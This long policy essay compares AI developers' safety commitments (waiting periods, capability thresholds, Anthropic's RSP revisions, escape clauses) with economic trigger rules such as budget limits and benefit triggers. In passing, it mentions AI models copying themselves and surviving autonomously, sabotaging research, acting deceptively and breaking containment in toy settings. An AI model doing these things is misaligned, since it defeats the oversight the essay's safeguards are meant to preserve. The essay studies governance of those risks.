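A waiting period takes effect each time a company finishes a new model, so it spreads the delay over many small steps. The proposal in Amodei's essay would prevent companies from using a much stronger model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially. Anthropic has started with 14 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the company's commitment, which covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". InfoQ reports that Anthropic may still use a new model for safety research during that time.

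Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei recommends for the industry. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. A company acting alone does carry a burden that a law would impose on everyone. Amodei calls the period an experiment that may be extended, and thinks that even a short one stops a finished model from immediately starting work on its successor.

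Researchers have estimated the effect with AI Futures' model of how AI might speed up its own development. The table's first two columns come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the last comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
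|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The later delays are longer than the wait itself because the wait applies to every new generation. They are still well under a year because researchers keep using the previous generation, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so their agreement doesn't make either more reliable. Lifland also generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement.

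Häggström is harsher about the 14-day wait. He assumes for the sake of argument that only six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits would then add just 84 days, even if the company did no useful research during them.

The wait also depends on a hard line, since somebody must decide which models are strong enough to require it. If the law compared each model with the one before, a company could release five in a row that were each 8 per cent better and claim that none was a large advance, although the total gain would be 47 per cent. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a design that instead compares each new model with the last one that completed a wait, so small gains accumulate until the company has to stop and test.

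Under that design, a developer would file a short digital fingerprint of a model's weights with an auditor and then test the model for at least 10 days, a minimum that could rise to 90. If a model were already causing damage, the auditor could let the developer use one named replacement early, but only to deal with that incident. This exception is much narrower than a general exemption for emergencies.

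Waits and compute caps could work together. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps alone as about as good as waits alone, or slightly better, but favours combining them if politics allowed. The cap slows research immediately, while the wait has more effect over the long run and keeps developers from using the newest model to build its successor.

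### Ending a safeguard

A waiting period ends on a known day, which gives it an off-trigger that most AI commitments lack. Economists generally dislike fixed end dates for relief programmes, because people may still need help when the date arrives. Early in 2021, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth urged Congress to replace them with economic conditions. Under one bill, extra unemployment benefits would have ended in a state once its three-month average unemployment rate was below 5.5 per cent and the national average was also below 5.5 per cent and had fallen for two months in a row.

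Another plan would have raised food assistance by 15 per cent in a recession, then held benefits fixed until food prices caught up. At 3 per cent food inflation, this would take nearly five years. The increase would fade gradually without cutting any family's payment in dollars, but its pace would depend on inflation instead of on whether people had found work.

The end of a waiting period isn't tied to the danger either. If tests on day 13 find something alarming, a 14-day rule alone would still allow the model to be deployed on day 15. A better rule would end the wait only after the minimum time had passed and the model had met a stated standard.

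Anthropic's other current delay depends on a vague condition. The company has postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Since Anthropic hasn't said what progress would satisfy it, outsiders won't be able to tell in January whether it has met its own standard or just decided to stop waiting. Lifland's modelling suggests that this six-week delay, without a halt to research, will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate.

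Off-triggers for permanent safeguards are rarer still, partly because a capability, unlike a recession, doesn't end. A simpler reason may be that a company able to rewrite its own rule doesn't need to specify in advance when it will stop applying it. Promising to remove a safeguard is also bad publicity, even when the safeguard is useless.

A workable off-trigger would therefore have to depend on something other than a drop in the model's capability, such as evidence that the original threshold was wrong, that a better safeguard has replaced the old one, or that the outside world has become harder to attack. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA might screen every order so well that a model's advice no longer helped anyone make a pathogen. The rule would have to specify what evidence is needed and who judges it, and set a stricter standard for removing protections than for adding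 them. It could also remove them in stages, starting with vetted users, and restore them automatically if a later test went badly.

Under Basel's guide, regulators normally give banks up to a year's notice before raising the extra capital requirement, but can lower it immediately, because a bank in a crisis needs to be able to use its capital. AI safeguards should probably do the opposite, going on quickly and coming off slowly, because a missing safeguard can do far more harm than a needless one.

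### The case for a hard line

Softer rules leave more room for argument, because once a rule allows some amount of a dangerous activity, a company can always ask for a little more. If a company must spend 25 per cent of its compute on published safety research, it can ask for 22 this year because of a competitor's launch, and 19 the year after. Each request looks reasonable, and refusing it seems petty. If the rule is instead a single line that everybody knows about, a company that wants to cross it has to ask openly for an exception.

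Thomas Schelling made this argument about war in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He wrote that both sides can easily recognise a rule against all use of poison gas without negotiating, whereas "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. Enemies who can't talk can still keep to a complete ban. AI companies can talk, but they don't trust each other much, so a limit they can recognise without studying each other's accounts has some of the same appeal.

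A hard line can also be easier to check. AI Futures argues that a government could favour a friendly company more easily under a system of risk assessments than under fixed compute rules, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A breach of a numerical limit is plain. A compute share has some of the advantages of a hard line even though its level can change, because everyone knows which number applies each month.

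Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises rules that let a company continue as long as it can argue convincingly that its model is safe. He believes that nobody yet knows how to make a sound argument of this kind for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so companies under pressure would get weak arguments approved. He also objects to slowing down only when danger is close, because the measures used to slow down may not work as well as expected. The first objection supports firm limits over judgement, and the second supports slowing down well before any single line. A compute cap could meet both objections if it tightened early and auditors could check its level.

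But a line is only as easy to verify as the quantity it uses. "No training runs above 10²⁶ operations" is fairly easy to check, but only if inspectors can see all of a company's computers. "No model that could double the pace of research" is just as abrupt and much harder to check. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could get around almost any limit on its research, including a waiting period, by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored machines.

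Bank regulation uses both kinds of rule. Under Basel's standards, a bank's best-quality capital must be at least 4.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, and the sloping requirement sits on top of that minimum. A bank whose capital falls into this upper layer faces limits on dividends and bonuses, which tighten the further it falls. Falling below the minimum is a much more serious breach, and supervisors can then close the bank or force it to raise capital.

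An AI rule could likewise combine a gradual limit on how fast a company improves its models with a fixed ban on releasing any model that lacks certain protections. The ban would suit abrupt dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights, where a partial safeguard may provide almost no protection. Since nobody can identify the exact speed at which research becomes unsafe, a gradual limit would suit its pace better.

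## Who can override a trigger, and what has happened when they did?

A fixed ban protects people only if the party it binds can't lift it once it becomes burdensome. In most of the economic cases, the bound party could lift the restriction. Congress passed laws limiting its own deficits, then rewrote them when deficits approached the limits. An AI company can rewrite its own framework much more easily.

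An override can take four forms. Suspension keeps the rule in place but temporarily turns off its response. Redefinition changes the threshold or what counts towards it. Repeal removes the rule. Neglect leaves the rule unchanged, but nobody does what it requires when the trigger fires.

### Four budget rules

Germany has suspended its "debt brake" four times. The rule, in the constitution since 2009, limits the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit after allowing for the state of the economy) to 0.35 per cent of GDP. A majority of members of the Bundestag, the lower house, can suspend the limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the state's control, but they must also adopt a plan to repay the extra debt. They suspended it for 2020, 2021 and 2022. The government then tried to keep €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing for climate projects. The Constitutional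 Court struck this down in November 2023, and the Bundestag had to suspend the limit for 2023 as well, when the year was almost over. In March 2025 the Bundestag amended the constitution to exempt defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP. The amendment needed a two-thirds majority and passed with 24 votes to spare.

The 1985 US deficit law, known as Gramm–Rudman–Hollings, is the clearest case of redefinition. It set annual deficit targets that fell over time and required across-the-board spending cuts if the projected deficit was too far above the target.

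| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985, $bn | Target set in 1987, $bn | Actual deficit, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

In September 1987, with the next deficit target out of reach, Congress raised it by a third and moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. It missed the new targets too. The law checked a forecast at the start of the year, not the final deficit, so an optimistic forecast was the easiest way to comply. Congress also once moved a military payday a few days earlier, into a fiscal year that had already been checked. By autumn 1990 the law called for cuts of about $85 billion. Congress replaced the fixed targets with limits on spending and a rule that new tax cuts and benefits had to be offset elsewhere in the budget.

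Congress overrode Medicare's formula for paying doctors many times before repealing it. From 1998, the formula cut doctors' fees if spending on their services rose above a target tied to economic growth. The only cut to take effect was 4.8 per cent, in 2002. Congress cancelled or replaced every later cut, in 17 laws between 2003 and 2014. The formula kept a running total of past overspending, and Congress usually cancelled a cut without forgiving the overspending behind it, so the scheduled cut grew from about 4 per cent in 2003 to 27 per cent in 2012. In April 2015, with a 21 per cent cut due, Congress repealed the formula by 392 votes to 37 in the House and 92 to 8 in the Senate.

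Medicare also has a trigger that politicians have ignored. Under a 2003 law, its trustees issue a funding warning if they project, two years in a row, that general taxation will soon pay for more than 45 per cent of the programme. The president must then send Congress a bill to fix the problem, and Congress must consider it quickly. The trustees issued the first warning in 2007. President Bush sent a bill in February 2008, and in July the House voted to switch off its own fast-track procedure. The trustees kept issuing warnings every year until 2013, and again every year from 2018 to at least 2025. Barack Obama's administration treated the duty to send a bill as advisory and sent none. Politicians could avoid the rule without repealing it, because it required them to act and ignoring it had no consequence.

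### Do costly rules fare worse?

All four of these rules imposed losses, and every override spared somebody those losses. Extended Benefits (EB) pays money out, but Congress overrode it for a similar reason in December 2010. EB's look-back compared a state's current unemployment with the two previous years. Unemployment had stopped rising, so EB was about to end in many states, and Congress let states use the three previous years instead.

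In the earlier hypothetical state, benefits ended in the third autumn, when total unemployment was 8.2 per cent. The rate three years before was 5.6 per cent, so the longer look-back would have kept 20 weeks of benefits going (8.2 ÷ 5.6 = 1.46), but for only one more year. By then, all three comparison years would have been above 8 per cent. Something similar happened in 2012, when EB ended in most states even though the longer look-back was available. Congress renewed the longer look-back until the end of 2013 but never extended it to a fourth year.

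The 2010 change was drafted much like the 1987 change to Gramm–Rudman–Hollings. In both cases, legislators saw what a rule was about to do and changed the comparison it used. The 2010 change looks better because it served the programme's purpose, whereas the 1987 change gave up part of the law's purpose to avoid the cuts.

To see whether rules that impose costs really do worse, it helps to add a few more of each kind.

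| Rule | What following it does | What legislators did |
|---|---|---|
| Gramm–Rudman–Hollings, 1985–90 | Cuts spending | Raised the targets once, then replaced them |
| Medicare doctors' fees, 1998–2015 | Cuts fees | Cancelled or replaced every cut after 2002, then repealed the formula |
| Statutory pay-as-you-go, from 2010 | Cuts spending after unfunded tax cuts or benefits | Postponed or wiped out the balances, so that no cut had taken effect by the end of 2025 |
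| Budget Control Act, 2011–21 | Caps and cuts spending | Let $85 billion of cuts begin in 2013, then raised the caps for every later year |
| EB, from 1970 | Pays unemployed people | Tightened the triggers in 1981, loosened them in the early 1990s and in 2010 |
| US Social Security price increases, from 1975 | Raises pensions | Delayed the increase by six months once, in 1983 |
| British "triple lock", from 2011 | Raises pensions by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5 per cent | Suspended the earnings link once, for 2022 |

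Legislators loosened all four of the rules that impose costs, most of them repeatedly. They less often changed the rules that pay out, and some of those changes reduced payments. In 1981 Congress abolished EB's national trigger and raised the compulsory state threshold from 4 to 5 per cent. Britain dropped the earnings link in a year when pandemic distortions had pushed earnings growth above 8 per cent.

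Seven rules can't prove much, especially since people remember the ones that impose costs because they failed. The table also suggests that the size of a cut matters. The 2011 law's 2 per cent cut to Medicare payments has applied for most of the time since April 2013, whereas doctors never took the 21 per cent cut. Still, the difference between the two groups of rules is large and has an obvious explanation. Cutting doctors' fees hurts an organised group at once and helps taxpayers a little, later. Cutting pensions also hurts an organised group, so politicians leave the pension rules alone.

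If this carries over to AI, capability thresholds are like the deficit targets. They place an immediate burden on a company, its investors and its customers, and the people they protect may never know they were at risk. The company can also change the thresholds.

### The Bank of England's 7 per cent

An override can also be the right decision, as the Bank of England's was in 2014. In August 2013, under its new governor, Mark Carney, the Bank said it would not raise interest rates from 0.5 per cent at least until unemployment fell to 7 per cent. Unemployment was then 7.8 per cent, and the Bank thought the fall would probably take about three years. The promise would lapse under any of three conditions, which the Bank called "knockouts": if the Bank forecast inflation of 2.5 per cent or more in 18 to 24 months' time, if people's expectations of inflation became unstable, or if low rates threatened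 financial stability.

None of the three applied, but the forecast proved wrong. In January 2014, five months after the promise, official figures put unemployment at 7.1 per cent. Firms were hiring quickly, but output per worker was weak and many people wanted more hours, so the economy had more slack than the unemployment rate implied. On 12 February the Bank dropped the single threshold and said it would look at a broad range of indicators of spare capacity. The published rate fell below 7 per cent in April. The Bank did not raise interest rates until November 2017.

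The Bank had always said that 7 per cent was a point at which to reconsider, not an automatic trigger, so it did not break its word. Inflation fell almost to zero in 2015, which suggests that raising rates at 7 per cent would have been a mistake. But the change hurt the Bank's credibility, because businesses and borrowers had taken the number as a signal. In June 2014 Pat McFadden, a member of parliament, told Carney that the Bank was behaving like an unreliable boyfriend.

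Anthropic made a similar change in October 2024. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation but requires no new safeguards. Anthropic had set the original level while it was still working out what the danger was, and now believed that a model at that level would not need ASL-3 protection. That may well be correct, but it is harder to check than the Bank's change, which people could judge afterwards from the inflation figures. Nobody publishes a comparable series for the danger from self-copying models.

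### Why a sensible promise becomes unattractive

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where a government doesn't want people to build. It announces that it won't pay for flood defences, but once houses exist, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People can predict this, so they build. The government's best plan changes once the houses are there, even though it didn't lie and its aims are the same.

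A safety promise has the same structure. Let b be what a company gains by making it, such as recruits, trust and imitation by rivals. Let x be the cost of keeping the promise once the trigger fires, and c the cost of breaking it. At the start, the promise is attractive if b is greater than the expected value of x. By the time the trigger fires, the company has already had most of b. On self-interest alone, it keeps the promise only if

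c ≥ x.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Theorists call making a public promise "tying one's hands". It adds to c because an audience will punish whoever breaks the promise. Patell and Guest call the weakness of this approach the "power shift problem", meaning that a penalty that is large by today's standards can be trivial compared with what a country could gain from much more powerful AI. They also describe a "type shift", in which the people in charge are replaced or come to want different things.

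Their paper is about governments, but both problems seem to apply to companies. Suppose breaking a promise would cost a company $500 million in lost trust. That is enough to protect the promise when a six-month delay would cost $100 million, but not when the same delay would cost $5 billion. The decision-makers also change. Anthropic was a private company when it wrote its first policy in 2023, and it has had public shareholders since November 2026. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Shareholders might be just as forgiving of a broken safety promise that let a product come out sooner.

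There should be a limit on c, because nobody can foresee every situation. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models this for central banks. In her model, the government makes the central bank independent but keeps the power to overrule it at a cost, and the best cost is above zero but finite. In normal times the cost deters the government from interfering. In an extreme crisis the government would accept the cost, so the bank anticipates this and adjusts its policy just enough to avoid being overruled.

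A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the cost should be finite. Suppose breaking a promise would do $1 billion of harm to others, and keeping it would cost the company $200 million in an ordinary year and $5 billion in a rare emergency.

| Cost of overriding | Ordinary year | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Company breaks the promise, to save $200 million | Company breaks the promise |
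| $1 billion | Company keeps it | Company breaks it, which is better overall |
| Infinite | Company keeps it | Company spends $5 billion to prevent $1 billion of harm |

Ideally, the penalty for overriding a trigger equals the harm the override does to others. Germany's rule roughly follows this principle, since the Bundestag can suspend the borrowing limit but must adopt a repayment plan and may have to defend the suspension in court. Congress attached no such conditions to overriding its deficit targets. The principle fails for the worst AI risks, because no company could pay a penalty equal to the harm from a catastrophe. Penalties alone are not enough for those risks, so it matters more who has the power to override.

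### Escape clauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's first policy had a very narrow escape clause, which Williams and Freund quote in a footnote to their study of RSP 3.0. The company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that an imminent global catastrophe was likely, and AI would help to stop it. The second version was much broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

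The second version did commit Anthropic, if it used the clause, to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. This is the kind of deterrent Lohmann argued for, though a modest one for a company that already wanted regulation.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to the second version of its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse than one that only mentions competition, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

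Both companies changed their rules without needing an escape clause. On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. It explained that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later, it activated ASL-3, the point at which the old commitment would have required tests for ASL-4.

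Anthropic made a smaller change even closer to the trigger, eight days before it activated ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard had not required Anthropic to be able to stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from stealing a model. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to extend this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research objected at the time that a company shouldn't lower a requirement at the last minute to meet it.

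Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. For automated research, the concern at that level was sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't depend on stolen weights. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model at once. The timing is the bigger problem. If Anthropic had made the same change a year earlier, or a year after meeting the original standard, people would have had much less reason to suspect it of fitting the rule to its defences.

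In 2026 OpenAI did the reverse, acting on its rule before changing it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported the first pause in work on Astra ten days before the company announced that it was rewriting its framework. The practices OpenAI has described since then are mostly stricter. But in late September it was still working on a framework to codify its new safety cases, and until one exists it is hard for outsiders to know which text binds the company.

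### The dispute over RSP 3.0

The largest override so far came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy and removed the commitment to pause if it could not keep risks at an acceptable level. Under the four forms, this counts as a repeal of the main response, though most of the thresholds remained in some form.

Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy: its ambiguous test results had weakened its public case for action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards that the higher levels would need looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic had considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Congress took something like that easy option in 1987. Anthropic deserves some credit for openly announcing what it had given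 up.

Anthropic's deeper argument is that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic writes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore removed the commitment before any rival had forced it to choose between stopping and continuing.

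Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real but still have several concerns. If a company that had promised to pause had instead released a model without adequate safeguards, it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. Pausing would have been a believable signal that the danger was serious. A company that reports an unacceptably high risk and then justifies going ahead won't get the same reaction. Williams and Freund also fear that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will treat the change as permission to weaken their own.

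They also point to a change in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors had weaker ones. Under the new one, version 3.0, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, both policies would lead to the same safeguards. But Anthropic will often be unsure what its competitors are doing, and the main practical loss in version 3.0 is that it will then default to weaker safeguards instead of strong ones.

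They nonetheless judge the change fairly favourably overall, because they think the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, but it would then have been tempted to argue that its models added only a little to the existing risk, even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment openly and publish more about its risks, which is the option they prefer. Losing the pause troubled them less than it troubled others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

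Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. Williams and Freund write that many people understood the pause as binding, that Anthropic did not correct them, and that some now feel the company made the commitment look firmer than it was. The escape clause is a partial defence, since anyone who read the footnotes could see that the commitment was conditional. But a company that gains trust from the main text can't fairly rely on a footnote when the commitment becomes hard to keep. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, calls the old commitment to pause "implied", while others argue that it was stronger.

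Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Anthropic used that freedom in November 2026, when it postponed its next main training run. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei described the decision as proactive and not a response to any incident. The company has therefore still delayed training after removing its commitment to pause, but without that commitment, nobody outside the company can say when it must.

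Nolan also reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence against the assumption that investors always punish caution, because it reflects only one morning's trading and the same essay called for laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors too.

### Competition or convenience?

A company that relaxes its own rule will tend to blame competition, whether it is under real pressure from a rival or just finds the rule inconvenient. Some facts can help to distinguish the two cases. If competition is the reason, an identifiable rival should have crossed the line without adequate safeguards. The company should relax only the safeguards that the rival's conduct has made pointless, and restore them if the rival improves. The table applies these tests to the changes described above. The last column is a judgement that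 Anthropic and OpenAI might dispute.

| Change | Reason the company gave | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic turns the self-copying threshold into a checkpoint, October 2024 | The original level was too low | Correction |
| Anthropic drops its commitment on tests for the next level, March 2025 | Unnecessary complexity | Convenience |
| OpenAI adds a clause about rivals, April 2025 | A rival's release could change the risks | Competition, if ever used |
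| Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3, May 2025 | Theft by insiders matters little at this level | Convenience, or a badly timed correction |
| Anthropic removes the commitment to pause, February 2026 | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Competition, but anticipated |

The argument for the last change depends on two quantities. Let r be the catastrophic risk that a company's own models add while it stays at the frontier, and let s be the amount by which its presence there lowers the risk from everyone else, through its research, its example and its influence on laws. Pausing makes the world safer only if r > s. If r is 2 percentage points, a pause raises total risk by a point when s is 3 and lowers it by a point when s is 1.

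Some evidence suggests that s is above zero. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have done so altogether. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, which would lower s. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts more weight on that concession. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety practices, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". If he is right, s could be negative, and competition would be no excuse.

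Nobody has measured either quantity, and the company that wants to continue estimates both. The argument may still be right, but a company can therefore invoke it at any time, whether or not a competitor has done anything, so distinguishing competition from convenience requires some outside evidence about rivals.

### Raising the cost of an override

Publishing policy changes is the easiest way to discourage overrides. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy, with a list of the changes, on or before the day it takes effect. This lets critics find a weakened footnote, but it doesn't give them time to object before the change applies. A notice period would give them that time. If changes that weaken a safeguard had required 90 days' notice, Anthropic would have had to meet the original insider standard when it activated ASL-3, or admit that it hadn't.

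Published goals have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company calls public but non-binding, and the company says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic completed one of these goals, an internal system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months before the target date. That is a good sign, but the company chose a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, and nobody has yet seen what it does when a goal conflicts with a launch.

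Requiring other people's approval makes a trigger still harder to override, provided that they are willing to refuse. At Anthropic, if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. To change the policy itself, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer need the approval of the board, which only has to consult the Trust. So in one respect it is easier to rewrite the rule than to make an exception under it. An escape clause that is hard to use protects a rule only if the rule is at least as hard to amend. Anthropic never used its old escape clause, which carried a duty to lobby for regulation, and rewrote the policy instead.

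Employees could make a quiet override harder, since they are likely to notice it first. But in July 2026, Anthropic stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see its fully unredacted risk reports. It now requires that at least 200 people see them, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

A law binds an AI company more strongly than the company's own commitment because the company can't repeal it. The American budget rules were laws too, and they failed, but Congress was overriding limits on itself. In Germany, where changing the limit takes a two-thirds vote in both houses and a court can enforce it, the rule lasted longer and exceptions were harder to make. An AI company bound by a statute would have less power to override it than either legislature had, because it could lobby for an exemption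 but couldn't grant itself one.

Existing law does only part of this. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can penalise a company for breaking its framework but not for weakening it first. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that federal legislation should set minimum requirements that states can add to, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for harm. Such liability would add to c after an accident even if the company had rewritten its framework beforehand.

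Mutual commitments directly address the excuse of competition. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, OpenAI has proposed shared limits, arguing in part that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. Anthropic already promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and costs no more to adopt, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

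Such commitments are fragile if each one depends on every other company, because a single holdout releases the rest. For example, Anthropic's duty to delay until it matches its competitors applies only if all those with highly capable models can make strong safety arguments. With five competitors, each independently 80 per cent likely to manage this, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Under clauses like OpenAI's, one company's decision to relax its safeguards in response to a rival can give the next company a reason to relax its own. A law that bound the holdout would remove that excuse, at least in the countries that passed it.

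## Which lessons carry over to AI, and what would a commitment built on them say?

At least five differences between recessions and AI capabilities affect how far the economic record applies. One is that recessions recur, so economists can test a trigger on past ones, whereas an AI developer may cross a particular threshold only once. Sikand and Zhang's surviving rules caught all 12 American recessions between 1947 and 2021, but even that record doesn't exclude a rule that misses one in five. A rule with a 22 per cent chance of missing any given recession would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 12 (0.78¹²). By the same 5 per cent standard, one success at an AI threshold is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent.

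Developers therefore can't tune a threshold as economists tuned the Sahm rule, by finding the lowest value that would have given no false alarms. This strengthens the case for several small, early thresholds, because crossing them gives a company practice and data before it reaches the most important one. AI Futures recommends piloting its proposals now for a similar reason. It thinks the most useful pilot would reserve 5 to 20 per cent of a company's computing power for published safety research.

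Recessions also end, whereas a capability rarely goes away, so an AI off-trigger usually can't depend on the indicator falling. The pace of AI research is a partial exception because it can slow down, though a slower pace may only mean that the restrictions are working. Writing a release condition that somebody could meet therefore matters more for AI than for stimulus. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, warns against demanding a formal proof of safety or near-total consensus, because waiting has risks too. He assumes that about 0.75 per cent of people die each year, that civilization faces a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of some other catastrophe, and that safe superintelligence would remove both. On those assumptions, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on whose interests count.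 He thinks the first few years of delay would easily achieve that reduction, but that decades of delay might not.

A government that pays benefits three months late can still pay the arrears, but it has no equivalent remedy after an engineered pandemic. For such harms, economists' dislike of false alarms carries over badly, and their findings about delay matter more.

The good record of pension and benefit rules also gives little reason to expect AI commitments to hold, because those rules pay people, while AI commitments restrain the companies that make them, as the deficit rules restrained Congress. One remedy would be to give somebody a stake in seeing the commitment kept. Under AI Futures' proposal, a company could meet its safety quota by donating computing power to outside AI safety nonprofits, and those groups would probably complain loudly if it stopped.

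Finally, AI developers and their governments compete with one another, whereas a finance ministry has no rival that gains when it follows its own rule. Carlsmith argues that people often misdescribe the AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. In his example, country A faces a 50 per cent risk of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if country B does, and 10 per cent if both hold back. Suppose A values a future that it leads at 1, extinction at 0, and a future shared with B at m. If B holds back, racing is worth 0.5 to A and holding back is worth 0.9m, so A should hold back whenever m is above about 0.56. If B races, A does better by racing too. When m is above that threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other.

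In a stag hunt, a mistaken belief that the rival is racing is enough to start a race. This strengthens the case for requiring outside evidence about rivals before a company may use an escape clause, but it also weakens any lesson that assumes one party controls the outcome. Carlsmith acknowledges that some players may also dismiss the danger and race regardless. AI Futures estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted, which limits how long a purely American commitment could hold back frontier AI development.

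### Rules written in hindsight

Nobody can replay the arrival of an AI capability to back-test a commitment, but we can ask what an old commitment would require now. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines one written in 2020 that would require developers to pause if an AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some degree of agency. The essay finds that models have done or nearly done all of these. It argues that companies should therefore pause at least until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and the companies have put them in place. It treats disputes over whether a model truly met the wording as secondary, because a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

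This exercise is a useful check on drift. If each model is only slightly more worrying than the last, people can get used to behaviour that would have alarmed them six years earlier. But the person writing the 2020 rule knew what had happened since 2020, and could choose triggers that had fired. Michaillat cut off his recession data at seven past dates to avoid this problem.

A fairer test would use rules that companies wrote in advance. There are only a few, and Anthropic changed two of the best candidates, its self-copying and junior-researcher thresholds, before anyone could say whether its models had crossed them. These cases are better evidence about overrides than about whether the thresholds were set at the right level.

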